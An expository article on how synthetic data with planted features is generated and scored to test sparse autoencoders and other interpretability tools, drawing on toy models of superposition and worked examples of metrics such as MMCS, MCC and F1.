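# Synthetic data with planted features for testing interpretability tools

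## How a synthetic data generator works

Researchers use synthetic data with planted features to test interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a neural network represents internally. A neural network turns each input, such as a passage of text, into a series of lists of numbers called activation vectors. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in these vectors, for example that the text is in French or mentions a dog. In a synthetic test, the experimenter chooses the features, mixes them into artificial activation vectors by a known rule, gives the tool only the vectors, and checks which features the tool recovers.

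Most of these tests concern the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units, called latents. They hope each latent matches one feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) notes that the true features of a language model are unknown. Researchers therefore rank SAEs by proxy scores, such as how well a few latents can classify texts by language or profession.

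Good proxy scores are easy to get. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of an SAE at random values or held them close to their random starting point. On real language models, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 for classification with few latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality scores for SAEs on trained language models and on models with random weights. Repeating the training also doesn't show which features, if any, are correct. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large SAEs on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found just 30% of the features in both.

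When features are planted, the experimenter knows each feature's direction, which samples it was active in and how strongly, and can check the tool's output against these facts. The experimenter can also make one feature rarer without changing anything else, which nobody can do cleanly in a trained language model.

### Features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Most generators are based on the hypothesis that, in real networks, each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and an activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes this hypothesis and its main complication, which is that a space of D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles. A network that stores more than D features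 must therefore let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading of one feature also includes part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

Suppose three features in a plane have unit direction vectors 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a cosine of −0.5, and that feature 1 is active with coefficient 2 and feature 2 with coefficient 1. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction. This gives 1.5 instead of 2 for feature 1, and 0 for feature 2, although feature 2 is active. Other combinations of the three directions also produce the same vector, because the directions sum to zero and adding the same amount to all three coefficients changes nothing. But only the planted combination has no negative coefficients and at most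 two active features. Sparsity, the assumption that few features are active at a time, therefore makes it possible to recover the original coefficients.

An SAE relies on that assumption. Its encoder computes the latent activations z from the activation vector x, and its decoder builds a reconstruction x̂ from them:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero (a ReLU) or keeps only the k largest values (TopK). Each latent has one column of W_dec, which is the direction it writes. Together these columns form the learned dictionary. The standard training loss is

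loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on latent activity, weighted by λ, which encourages the SAE to use few latents per sample. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty because its cut-off directly limits the number of active latents.

The L1 penalty, rather than anything in the data, makes latent values lower than the planted coefficients, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose one feature is active alone with coefficient a, and a latent already has exactly the right direction, with unit length. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. If a is less than λ/2, the latent does not activate at all. The loss also does not contain the planted directions. When an SAE recovers them, it does so as a by-product of minimizing reconstruction error and the L1 penalty.

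### The recipe and its settings

The common recipe has four steps.

1. Choose N directions d₁, …, d_N of length 1 in D dimensions. A typical method draws D random numbers from a normal distribution and divides the resulting vector by its length.
2. For each sample, draw a switch bᵢ for every feature: 1 with probability pᵢ, otherwise 0. The probability pᵢ is the feature's frequency.
3. For each active feature, draw an amplitude aᵢ, the size of its coefficient.
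4. Add everything up, with an optional constant offset μ:

x = Σᵢ bᵢ aᵢ dᵢ + μ

The Bernoulli-Gaussian model, which comes from older mathematical work on dictionary learning, switches each feature on independently at random and draws its amplitude from a normal distribution. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) extends the model to correlated and nested features. The remaining choices are settings, and each can make a tool look better or worse.

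N and D determine how crowded the space is. If N is no larger than D, all the directions can be at right angles, which eliminates interference. The first example in *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, a guide to the open-source library SAELens, has 16 features in 32 dimensions. Once N exceeds D, interference depends mostly on D and on the number k of features active at once. Two random unit directions have a dot product of typical size 1/√D, so k active features of amplitude 1 disturb the reading of an inactive one by about √(k/D). This is 0.45 for 20 active features in 100 dimensions and 0.61 for three in eight dimensions, so a small generator is not necessarily easy. Increasing N gives a tool more directions to confuse with the right one. Korznikov and colleagues criticize earlier tests for typically planting only about twice as many features as dimensions, and planted 32 times as many in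 their own.

Feature frequencies can be equal or long-tailed, with a few common features and many rare ones. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses both. In the long-tailed version, the feature of rank r has a probability proportional to r^(−β), with a scaling factor chosen to target an average of 60 active features for every β. Without this scaling, changing how unequal the frequencies are would also change how many features are active at once.

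The switches can also be drawn in two ways. If they are drawn independently, the number of active features varies between samples. With 100 features and p = 0.05, it averages five, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Other generators activate exactly k features in every sample, which suits a TopK SAE with the same k because it assumes a fixed number of active features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) used such data in *Position*, a paper on the consistency of SAE features, and set the SAE's k to the planted value. Their TopK SAE matched the planted directions with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for a standard SAE. Some of that difference may be due to the generator's fixed k.

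*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives every active feature an amplitude of 1. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) draws amplitudes from a standard normal distribution, so about half are negative. A latent behind a ReLU cannot output a negative number, so a single latent can follow such a feature in only about half of the samples where the feature is active.

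The generator setting that most limits what any tool could achieve is co-occurrence, or how often features appear together. By default, features occur independently. At the other extreme, two features always occur together, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) observe in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that no method can disentangle them. If their amplitudes also keep a fixed ratio, the data contain only one combined direction. The planted features are identifiable if the data determine them uniquely, and every tool fails when they are not.

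The offset shifts all samples by the same vector. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the offset in a single coordinate and varies its size, to imitate the coordinates with unusually large values in real networks. An SAE can absorb an offset in its decoder bias, but it has to learn to.

| Source | N | D | Active per sample | Amplitude |
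|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 16 | 8 | exactly 3 | normal, either sign |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 16 | 8 | exactly 3 | standard normal, either sign |
| *Beyond a Bag of Features*, smallest set-up | 10 to 100 | 50 | 2 to 20 on average | always 1 |
| *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* | 100 | 50 | exactly 5 | size of a standard normal draw, plus 0.5 |
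| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 on average | log-normal, median 1 |

### Planted directions and learned directions

In all the generators above the experimenter writes the directions into the activation vectors. No network is involved until the tool arrives. Elhage and colleagues planted their features one stage earlier. Their synthetic sample is a list of feature values, and a small network has to squeeze the list into fewer dimensions and restore it:

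h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the planted values and h is the activation vector. The direction of feature i is column i of W, which is learned in training. The experimenter knows the planted values but has to inspect W to learn whether and how the network stored each feature. In one example from *Toy Models of Superposition*, with 20 features and five hidden dimensions, a network without the final ReLU keeps the five most important features and drops the other fifteen. If a tool finds no trace of those fifteen in h, its result is correct.

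The two designs therefore test different things. Artificial activation vectors give an exact answer key for a tool, but they assume that real activation vectors have the same form. A small trained network shows how training arranges directions, but its answer key has to be worked out from its weights.

### How frequency and amplitude combine in the loss

Squared error does not treat planted features equally. Take one feature that fires independently of the others, with a direction of length 1. Its coefficient is ba, the switch times the amplitude. The coefficient averages pE[a], where E denotes an average over samples in which the feature is active, and its square averages pE[a²]. The feature therefore adds

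p E[a²] − (p E[a])²

to the total variance of the data. For independent features these contributions simply add up, even if the directions overlap. The same number is the price of leaving the feature out: if an SAE rebuilds everything else exactly and its bias supplies the missing feature's average, this is the squared error that remains.

At a constant amplitude of 1, the expression becomes p(1 − p). A feature with p = 0.1 then adds 0.09, about 90 times as much as one with p = 0.001, which adds about 0.001. The contribution grows with the square of the amplitude, so the rare feature would need an amplitude of about 9.5, the square root of 90, to contribute equally. Varying the amplitude around the same average also increases the contribution. With p = 0.1, amplitudes spread evenly between 0 and 1 add 0.031, while a constant amplitude of 0.5 adds 0.0225.

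A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with too few latents for all the features tends to use them for the common ones, because this lowers its training loss more. Peng and colleagues prove a version of this for squared error, assuming a suitable sparsity level and well-behaved data. Under these conditions, larger SAEs recover a larger share of the planted features, starting with the most prevalent. When a narrow SAE misses the rare features in a synthetic test, the frequencies and amplitudes that the experimenter chose are at least part of the reason.

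### Scoring the result

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the data that the reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always outputs the average vector scores 0. This metric is also biased towards common features. For example, a dataset might contain ten planted features with p = 0.1 and a hundred with p = 0.001, all with amplitude 1 and at right angles to one another. The ten common features contribute 0.9 to the variance, and the hundred rare ones contribute 0.1 in total. An SAE that perfectly reconstructs only the ten common features therefore has an explained variance of 0.90, even though it misses 91% of the features.

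L0 is the average number of active features or latents per sample. For planted features, it is the sum of their frequencies, so 100 features that are each active with probability p = 0.05 have an L0 of 5. If the SAE's latents have an L0 of 12 on the same data, the SAE is spreading the planted features over too many latents or its latents are firing when they should not.

Scores for directions are based on the cosine similarity between a planted direction and a latent's direction, which is 1 if the two coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an early report from the AI safety company Conjecture, introduced the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which is the average over planted features of each feature's similarity to its closest latent. Latents that are not the closest match to any planted feature do not affect the score.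 If the closest latents to two planted directions have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the MMCS is 0.7.

Some papers average over the latents instead of the planted features. The formula in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), for example, averages each latent's similarity to its closest planted direction. *Group-SAE* (2024), which compares SAEs with one another, warns that the score's meaning depends on which set the maximum is taken over. Suppose an SAE has two latents, and both copy the first of two planted features. Averaged over latents, the MMCS is a perfect 1, although neither latent matches the second feature.

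The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents this by matching latents and planted features one to one. Song and colleagues define it as the average absolute cosine similarity of the matched pairs, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the matching that maximizes this average. A second latent that copies feature 1 then has to pair with feature 2, and scores 0. Because the similarity is absolute, a latent pointing in the opposite direction from its feature still counts as a match.

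The table below gives the scores for two planted directions d₁ and d₂ at right angles.

| Latent directions | MMCS over planted features | MMCS over latents | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₂ and d₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d₁ and d₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| d₁ only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| d₁, d₁ and d₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| halfway between d₁ and d₂, and a third direction at right angles to both | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

MCC averages over the smaller of the two dictionaries, so an SAE with a single latent gets the maximum score for finding one of two planted features. It also doesn't penalize a duplicate latent once every planted feature has a match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore add a uniqueness score, the number of different planted features among the latents' best matches divided by the number of latents. If three latents best match d₁, d₁ and d₂, the score is 2/3. The effect of copying varies in practice. Paulo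 and Belrose compared SAEs trained on a real language model and found that one-to-one matching and the simple maximum gave the same value for the vast majority of latents.

Even random directions score above zero on all of these direction measures. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given planted direction has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so an MMCS of 0.4 in that setting is barely better than chance. Many papers also report the share of planted features whose best match exceeds a cut-off such as 0.8.

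O'Neill and colleagues apply MCC to the coefficients as well as the directions, but for coefficients it is a different calculation, based on the correlation between true and inferred values across samples. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that this version can reach 0.97 for latents that still mix the planted variables, if those variables are strongly correlated. It also rises for purely random latents when there are many latents and few samples.

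A latent's firings need separate scores, such as precision, recall and F1. Suppose a planted feature is active in 100 of 1,000 samples, and the latent matched to it fires in 80, of which 60 are correct. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct, 60/80 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the feature's active samples in which the latent fires, 60/100 = 0.6. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67. Accuracy is a poor measure for sparse features because a latent that never fires would be correct in 90% of these samples.

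Peng and colleagues define recovery of directions and recovery of firings separately, and an SAE can recover one without the other. A latent with exactly the planted direction has a cosine of 1, but if its threshold is too high, it misses every weak firing and has poor recall. Because the encoder and decoder have separate weights, a latent can also fire in exactly the right samples, with an F1 of 1, while writing a direction halfway between two features, with a cosine of 0.71.

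## Independent sparse inputs in Toy Models of Superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues planted only the feature values and let a network learn the directions in training. They wanted to find out when such a network uses superposition. Later studies have reused both the data generator and the network.

### The generator and the network

Each sample is a list of N values. A value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, independently of all the others. A feature's frequency is therefore p = 1 − S, and in most of the experiments all features have the same frequency. The network's two steps, from N values to D dimensions and back, combine into one formula:

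x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimizes the weighted squared error

loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

The weight Iᵢ is the feature's importance. It determines how much an error on that feature adds to the loss and has no effect on the samples.

Elhage and colleagues defend three assumptions behind this design. The first is that features are rare in natural data. Most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. The second is that there are far more useful features than neurons. The third is that some features are more useful than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector is especially useful to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform amplitudes arbitrary and say an exponential or power-law distribution would also be natural.

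Toy Models of Superposition also gives reasons for each part of the network. The decoder reuses W so that each feature has one candidate direction, its column of W, rather than the two it would have with separate encoder and decoder weights. The bias lets the network output the average value of a feature it does not store, and a negative bias also cuts off small amounts of interference. The network ends with a ReLU because real networks apply an activation function when they compute with features.

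The ReLU is essential. Suppose the network stores two features in opposite directions in one dimension, with W = [1, −1] and h = x₁ − x₂. If only feature 1 is active, with value 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the ReLU changes the second output from −0.8 to 0, so both outputs are correct. If both features are active, with values 0.8 and 0.3, then h = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is off by 0.3. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) analyzes this case for features that are always 0 or 1. The best linear reading explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, the share is 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a feature is 1. This is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and 0.99 for p = 0.01.

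### From ignoring a feature to storing it

The same two features show why sparsity matters. If the network keeps feature 1 and drops feature 2, it pays for the whole variance of feature 2, which for these amplitudes is

I₂ (p/3 − p²/4).

If it stores both in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are active, which has probability p². The error on each feature then equals the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. The total cost is

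(I₁ + I₂) p²/6.

As features become rarer, the loss from interference between them shrinks faster than the loss from dropping one. If the two features are equally important, storing both gives a lower loss than dropping one whenever p, the probability that a feature is active, is below 4/7. If feature 2 is only a tenth as important, p has to be below 0.16.

Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison of fixed weights, then trained networks to check it. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and the frequency of both from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The second feature was either ignored, stored opposite the first, or given the whole dimension. At certain settings the best weights changed abruptly from one arrangement to another, which they call a phase change.

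In a replication published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases. He found another arrangement, in which two features that are both frequent and important can share almost the same direction, and showed that one of the transitions is smooth. In a second replication, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions. The decoder therefore affects whether a planted feature ends up in the hidden layer, as the data does.

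Larger networks follow the same pattern. When a network has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, and every feature is always active, it stores only the two most important features, at right angles. When each feature is active with probability p = 0.2, the network stores four features as two opposite pairs, and at p = 0.1 it stores all five in a pentagon. With 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features enter superposition first as p falls, and the most important ones share their dimensions only at even lower p.

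### Shapes formed by equal features

To study the arrangement itself, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important, equally frequent features in 30 dimensions. They calculated how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

dimensionality of feature i = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the feature's column of W, and Ŵᵢ is the same column scaled to length 1. The sum includes the feature itself, so each feature in an opposite pair has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, the squared cosines with the other four features add up to 1.5, so the dimensionality is 1/2.5 = 2/5. As sparsity changed, the measured values clustered at a few such fractions.

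| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The explanation starts with one-hot samples. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the output for another feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ). A negative dot product causes no error, because the ReLU removes it, while a positive one causes an error unless the bias cancels it. Training therefore pushes the feature directions apart, much as electric charges on a sphere repel one another. The lowest-energy arrangements of a few charges are often regular shapes.

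If five features are each active with probability p = 0.05, 90% of the nonempty samples are one-hot. With 400 such features, an average of 20 are active at once, and one-hot samples practically never occur. The argument can still work because the features split into small groups, each forming one shape in its own perpendicular subspace, and features in different groups do not interfere with each other. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) derives such a grouping mathematically, under additional assumptions about how the network uses its dimensions.

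Elhage and colleagues warn that some of this structure seems "too elegant to be true" and may be partly specific to the toy model. They expect superposition to occur in real networks too, but are much less certain that the geometry will.

Later work with the same generator supports their caution. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained networks with separate encoder and decoder weights on up to 8,192 equal features. In one network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the weights linking each feature to its own output were all close to 1.29 and the biases all close to −0.18, while the weights between different features looked like random noise. As the number of features grew, the interference on each output approached a normal distribution, with no small set of features dominating it. In a pentagon, by contrast, all of a feature's interference comes from four others. Equal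 features alone are therefore not enough to produce small regular shapes.

### Unequal and correlated features

The shapes change when features differ in frequency. Elhage and colleagues started from a regular pentagon of five features with p = 0.05 and changed the frequency of one. The other four moved away from it as it became more frequent and closer as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two opposite pairs and dropped the rare feature. Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so they trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. A single training run can therefore store a different set of features from the best solution for the same data.

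Correlation changes which features share a dimension. In one experiment, two features in a set were always active in the same samples, though with independent amplitudes. The networks placed them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was not. When only one feature in a set could be active at a time, the networks placed the features in opposite directions, where they never interfere.

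With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the network merged some pairs completely, storing only the sum of the two features in one direction. No pairs merged when p was below about 0.05, and all three merged when p was between about 0.25 and 0.5.

Real data have much richer correlations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained the same network on lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Overlap can help with this data. "Christmas" is more likely to occur when "December" does, so interference from one improves the reconstruction of the other. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the months formed a circle. The clusters were clearest in networks with few hidden dimensions or with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

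In a smaller test, Prieto and colleagues planted 12 features with circular correlations. The network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six hidden dimensions, in opposite pairs with six to ten, and at right angles with 12. The same correlations can therefore produce different geometries, depending on the network's width. The view of interference as noise to be avoided depends on the features being independent, as they were in the 2022 generator.

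### Frequency and amplitude as separate settings

The 2022 generator changes how often features are active but always draws their amplitudes from the same distribution. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, kept the network, gave all features equal importance and wrote each value as a switch times an amplitude:

xᵢ = uᵢvᵢ

Feature i is active with frequency pᵢ, and its amplitude vᵢ is drawn from a uniform distribution whose mean and spread can be set separately. In the standard case, vᵢ ranges from 0 to 2, twice the range in Toy Models of Superposition (2022). Doubling the amplitudes rescales the best biases and the loss but doesn't change the best weight matrix W.

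They measured how many features a network represents from the lengths sᵢ of the columns of W:

r = (Σᵢ sᵢ²)² / Σᵢ sᵢ⁴

For example, if four columns have length 1 and six have length 0, r = 16/4 = 4. With 10,000 equally frequent features and an L0 of 50, narrow networks gave some features columns of substantial length and the rest columns of nearly zero length. The paper calls this partial representation. In wider networks, all columns had nearly the same length, which is full representation. In both phases, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

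The two phases come from a trade-off. Dropping a feature costs its variance, regardless of the network's width. Storing it adds interference, which increases with L0 and decreases with width. The critical width, at which the network begins to represent every feature, therefore grows roughly as

L0 × ln(N / L0).

This expression gives the critical width only up to a constant factor. For 10,000 features and an L0 of 50, it is about 265. In the experiments with these settings, networks with 350 or more dimensions were in the full-representation phase. Far below the critical width, the loss is proportional to L0 and depends only weakly on width. Far above it, the loss grows roughly as the square of L0 and is inversely proportional to width.

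A higher average number of active features increases both the loss and the critical width. A wider spread of amplitudes around the same mean also increases the loss but lowers the critical width. An experimenter who changes both at once could therefore see the loss rise without being able to predict whether the model stores more or fewer features.

Guo and colleagues also made frequencies unequal, with pᵢ proportional to i^(−ε). Networks represented common features first and the rarest last, so more unequal frequencies raised the critical width. Common features also received more room and less interference. Stored and ignored features remained distinct groups up to an ε of about 1. At ε = 2, with one feature active on average, column lengths declined continuously from common to rare features, with no clear boundary between the groups.

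These results show which of the 2022 conclusions depend on features being equal. Superposition also occurs when features have unequal frequencies. Networks can ignore features even when all are equally important, since narrow networks dropped thousands of features that were identical to the ones they kept. But a clean division into stored and ignored features requires frequencies that are not too unequal, and the regular shapes require equal features in small groups. In a variant of the large network that forced all columns to have the same length, Guo and colleagues found that interference was nearly normally distributed when there were far fewer dimensions than features, much as Cowsik and colleagues had.

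### The trained network as an answer key

Taking the directions from W is easy in this network, because the activation vector is just a weighted sum of the columns:

h = Σᵢ xᵢWᵢ

After training, the network is therefore an ordinary generator of artificial activation vectors, in which feature i has direction Ŵᵢ and amplitude xᵢ‖Wᵢ‖. The correct answers for an SAE are known exactly, but they can differ from the original list of planted features. If the network has stored four of five features and an SAE finds all four, counting the missing one as zero gives an MMCS of 0.8, although the SAE has made no mistake. If two correlated features have merged, the SAE should have one latent for both. When column lengths decline continuously, the score depends on the cut-off the experimenter chooses for counting a feature as stored.

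The MCC ignores the sign of the cosine, so it can miss errors when features form opposite pairs. Suppose two features point in opposite directions and two latents both copy the first. The MCC is 1, even though neither latent fires when only the second feature is active. A signed similarity such as the MMCS reveals the error.

Some firings cannot be recovered. In an opposite pair with W = [1, −1] and p = 0.1 for each feature, feature 2 is active in 10% of the samples where feature 1 is active. In half of those, feature 2 is the stronger of the two, which makes h negative. A latent that fires whenever h is positive therefore has no false positives for feature 1, but its recall is only 0.95. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case for the triangle: if all three features are active with the same value, h is zero, as it is in an empty sample, so no decoder can distinguish the two. A tool may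 therefore miss firings because of the network's compression.

The answer key also applies to only one trained network. Rotating all the columns of W together leaves the outputs unchanged, so only the angles between the directions can be compared across networks, not the directions themselves. These angles can also vary between training runs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared ten small classifiers for each type of input, with 30 classes in ten dimensions. The correlation between the angles in different runs averaged 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs and 0.88 for inputs with a shared correlation structure. Experimenters using independent inputs like those of the 2022 generator should therefore expect to read the directions from each trained network separately.

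Feature directions can be read from single columns of the weight matrix only because the network stores its inputs without computing anything from them. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to output the absolute value of each input, which ranged from −1 to 1. This network had a ReLU in the hidden layer and separate weights for input and output. With 100 features and 40 neurons, it again used superposition when features were rare. But positive and negative values of the same feature can activate different neurons in this network, so a single column of the input weights no longer gives the feature's direction.

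## One feature at a time or several, in one-hot and multi-hot inputs

A generator can activate exactly one feature per sample, which produces one-hot data, or allow several at once, which produces multi-hot data. One-hot data are appealing because every sample has a single correct label and no other active feature can interfere.

One-hot inputs also make a tool's task much easier. A one-hot activation vector is a planted direction multiplied by an amplitude, so dividing any sample by its length gives a planted direction exactly. Even with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, someone who collects these directions until every feature has appeared will reach an MMCS of 1 without separating any mixtures. Success on one-hot data is therefore weak evidence that an SAE can separate features that are active together.

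### How often a sample is one-hot

Sparse data can be far from one-hot. If N features are active independently with probability p, a sample is empty with probability (1 − p)^N and one-hot with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1). For 100 features, this gives:

| p | Average number active | Empty | One active | Two or more active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
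| 0.05 | 5 | 0.6% | 3.1% | 96.3% |
| 0.2 | 20 | almost never | almost never | almost always |

At p = 0.01, each feature is absent from 99% of samples, but 42% of the nonempty samples contain two or more features. How close the data are to one-hot depends on the average number of active features, Np, rather than on p alone. In SAEs for real language models, the average number of active latents is much higher than 1. *Beyond a Bag of Features* uses public SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, and the target averages for these SAEs range from about 10 to 150.

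Lowering p, the probability that each feature is active, brings the data closer to one-hot, but then most samples are empty and training slows down. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained the small network from Toy Models of Superposition with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension. Yet 8% of the features appeared to be in superposition at p = 0.05, and 82% at p = 0.01. Rare features had occurred in too few training batches for the weights to settle before training stopped.

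### Any number of features on a circle

If the data are one-hot and the amplitude is always 1, the same network can store any number of features in two dimensions without error. The network computes x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). For n ≥ 4 features, the columns of W can be spaced evenly around a circle of radius r. When only feature i is active, its output before the ReLU is r² + b, and the output of a feature at angle θ from it is r² cos θ + b.

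The largest unwanted outputs belong to the two neighbors, at an angle of 2π/n. Choosing

b = −r² cos(2π/n)

brings these to exactly 0. All other unwanted outputs are negative, so the ReLU removes them. The active feature's output is then r²(1 − cos(2π/n)), which equals 1 if

r² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)).

An empty sample also gives the correct answer, because b is zero or negative.

For n = 5, the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.309, so r² = 1.447 and b = −0.447. The active feature's output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its neighbors get 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the other two features get −1.618, which the ReLU changes to 0. The same formulas work for 100 features, with r² of about 507.

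This solution fails when amplitudes vary. At amplitude a, the active feature's output is 1 + r²(a − 1), or 0 if that is negative. With five features, an amplitude of 0.5 produces an output of 0.28, and any amplitude below 0.31 produces 0. With 100 features, an amplitude of 0.99 produces 0, while an amplitude of 1.01 produces about 6.1.

The network also fails when two of the five features are active. If two neighbors are active with amplitude 1, both of their outputs are 1.447 instead of 1. If two features that are not neighbors are active with amplitude 1, the sum of their columns points in the same direction as the column of the feature between them. The network outputs 0 for both active features and 0.447 for the inactive one between them.

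Constant amplitudes make multi-hot data easier for a similar reason. The negative bias that cuts off interference also lowers the outputs of active features. Longer columns can make up for this exactly at one amplitude, but not at every amplitude. Guo and colleagues derived a formula for wide networks in which the leading term of the loss is proportional to the variance of the amplitudes. That term vanishes when all amplitudes are equal, though some error from interference remains.

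The choice of loss can make storage look even easier. If the loss counts only the error on the active feature, a network without a ReLU or bias has zero loss on one-hot data at any amplitude and for any number of features, as long as every column has length 1. If the columns all point in different directions, the active feature also has the largest output, but its neighbors' outputs can be almost as large without adding to the loss. The number of features that "fit" in two dimensions therefore depends on the amplitudes, how many features are active at once, and the loss.

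In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved how much nearly one-hot data can help a related network that raises its outputs to an odd power m instead of applying a ReLU. Without superposition, a network with D hidden dimensions can reduce the loss by at most an amount proportional to pD. With superposition, the reduction can grow as pDᵐ if p is no more than about 1/Dᵐ. For D = 10 and m = 3, the reduction is about 100 times larger, up to a constant factor. The network in their proof then stores 1,000 features, but p can be at most about 0.001, so on average at most about one of them is active.

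### Samples that behave like features

The circle also explains how a network can memorize samples. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same network, with two hidden dimensions, on fixed sets of samples. They planted 10,000 features with p = 0.001 and rescaled every sample to length 1. About ten features are active in each sample, but only about 1% of pairs of samples share an active feature. Nearly all pairs are therefore at right angles, so each sample can take the place of a one-hot feature in the circle construction.

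When the training set was small, the hidden vectors of the samples formed a regular polygon with one corner per sample, while the feature directions looked disordered. With a large training set, the network stored five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. As the training set grew between these two sizes, the loss on new samples rose before it fell.

In an extension published with the paper, Adam Jermyn varied how often features occurred. Networks with two hidden dimensions began to learn features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set, which takes about 10,000 samples at p = 0.001. With fewer samples, a tool may correctly find directions that represent individual samples but still score poorly against the planted features. Drawing new samples throughout training avoids this problem. Even in a large data set, though, a single sample can gain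 its own direction if it is repeated often enough.

### Two groups of one-hot features

Many real inputs combine one feature from each of several groups. A picture of a simple object, for example, shows one color and one shape, such as a green circle or a red triangle. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) built the smallest data set of this kind for their LessWrong post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They wanted to test Demian Till's suggestion that the L1 penalty could make SAEs learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves.

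The data had four planted features in two groups, x₁ and x₂ in one and y₁ and y₂ in the other. Exactly one x and one y were active in each sample, and the four combinations were equally likely. Amplitudes were uniform between 0 and 1. The two active features had the same amplitude in one version of the data and independent amplitudes in the other.

Anders and colleagues first trained the network from Toy Models of Superposition, with two hidden dimensions, on these samples. The network stored x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions at right angles to the first pair. Elhage and colleagues had found the same opposite placement for mutually exclusive features. Each feature was active in half of all samples, so superposition did not depend on sparsity here.

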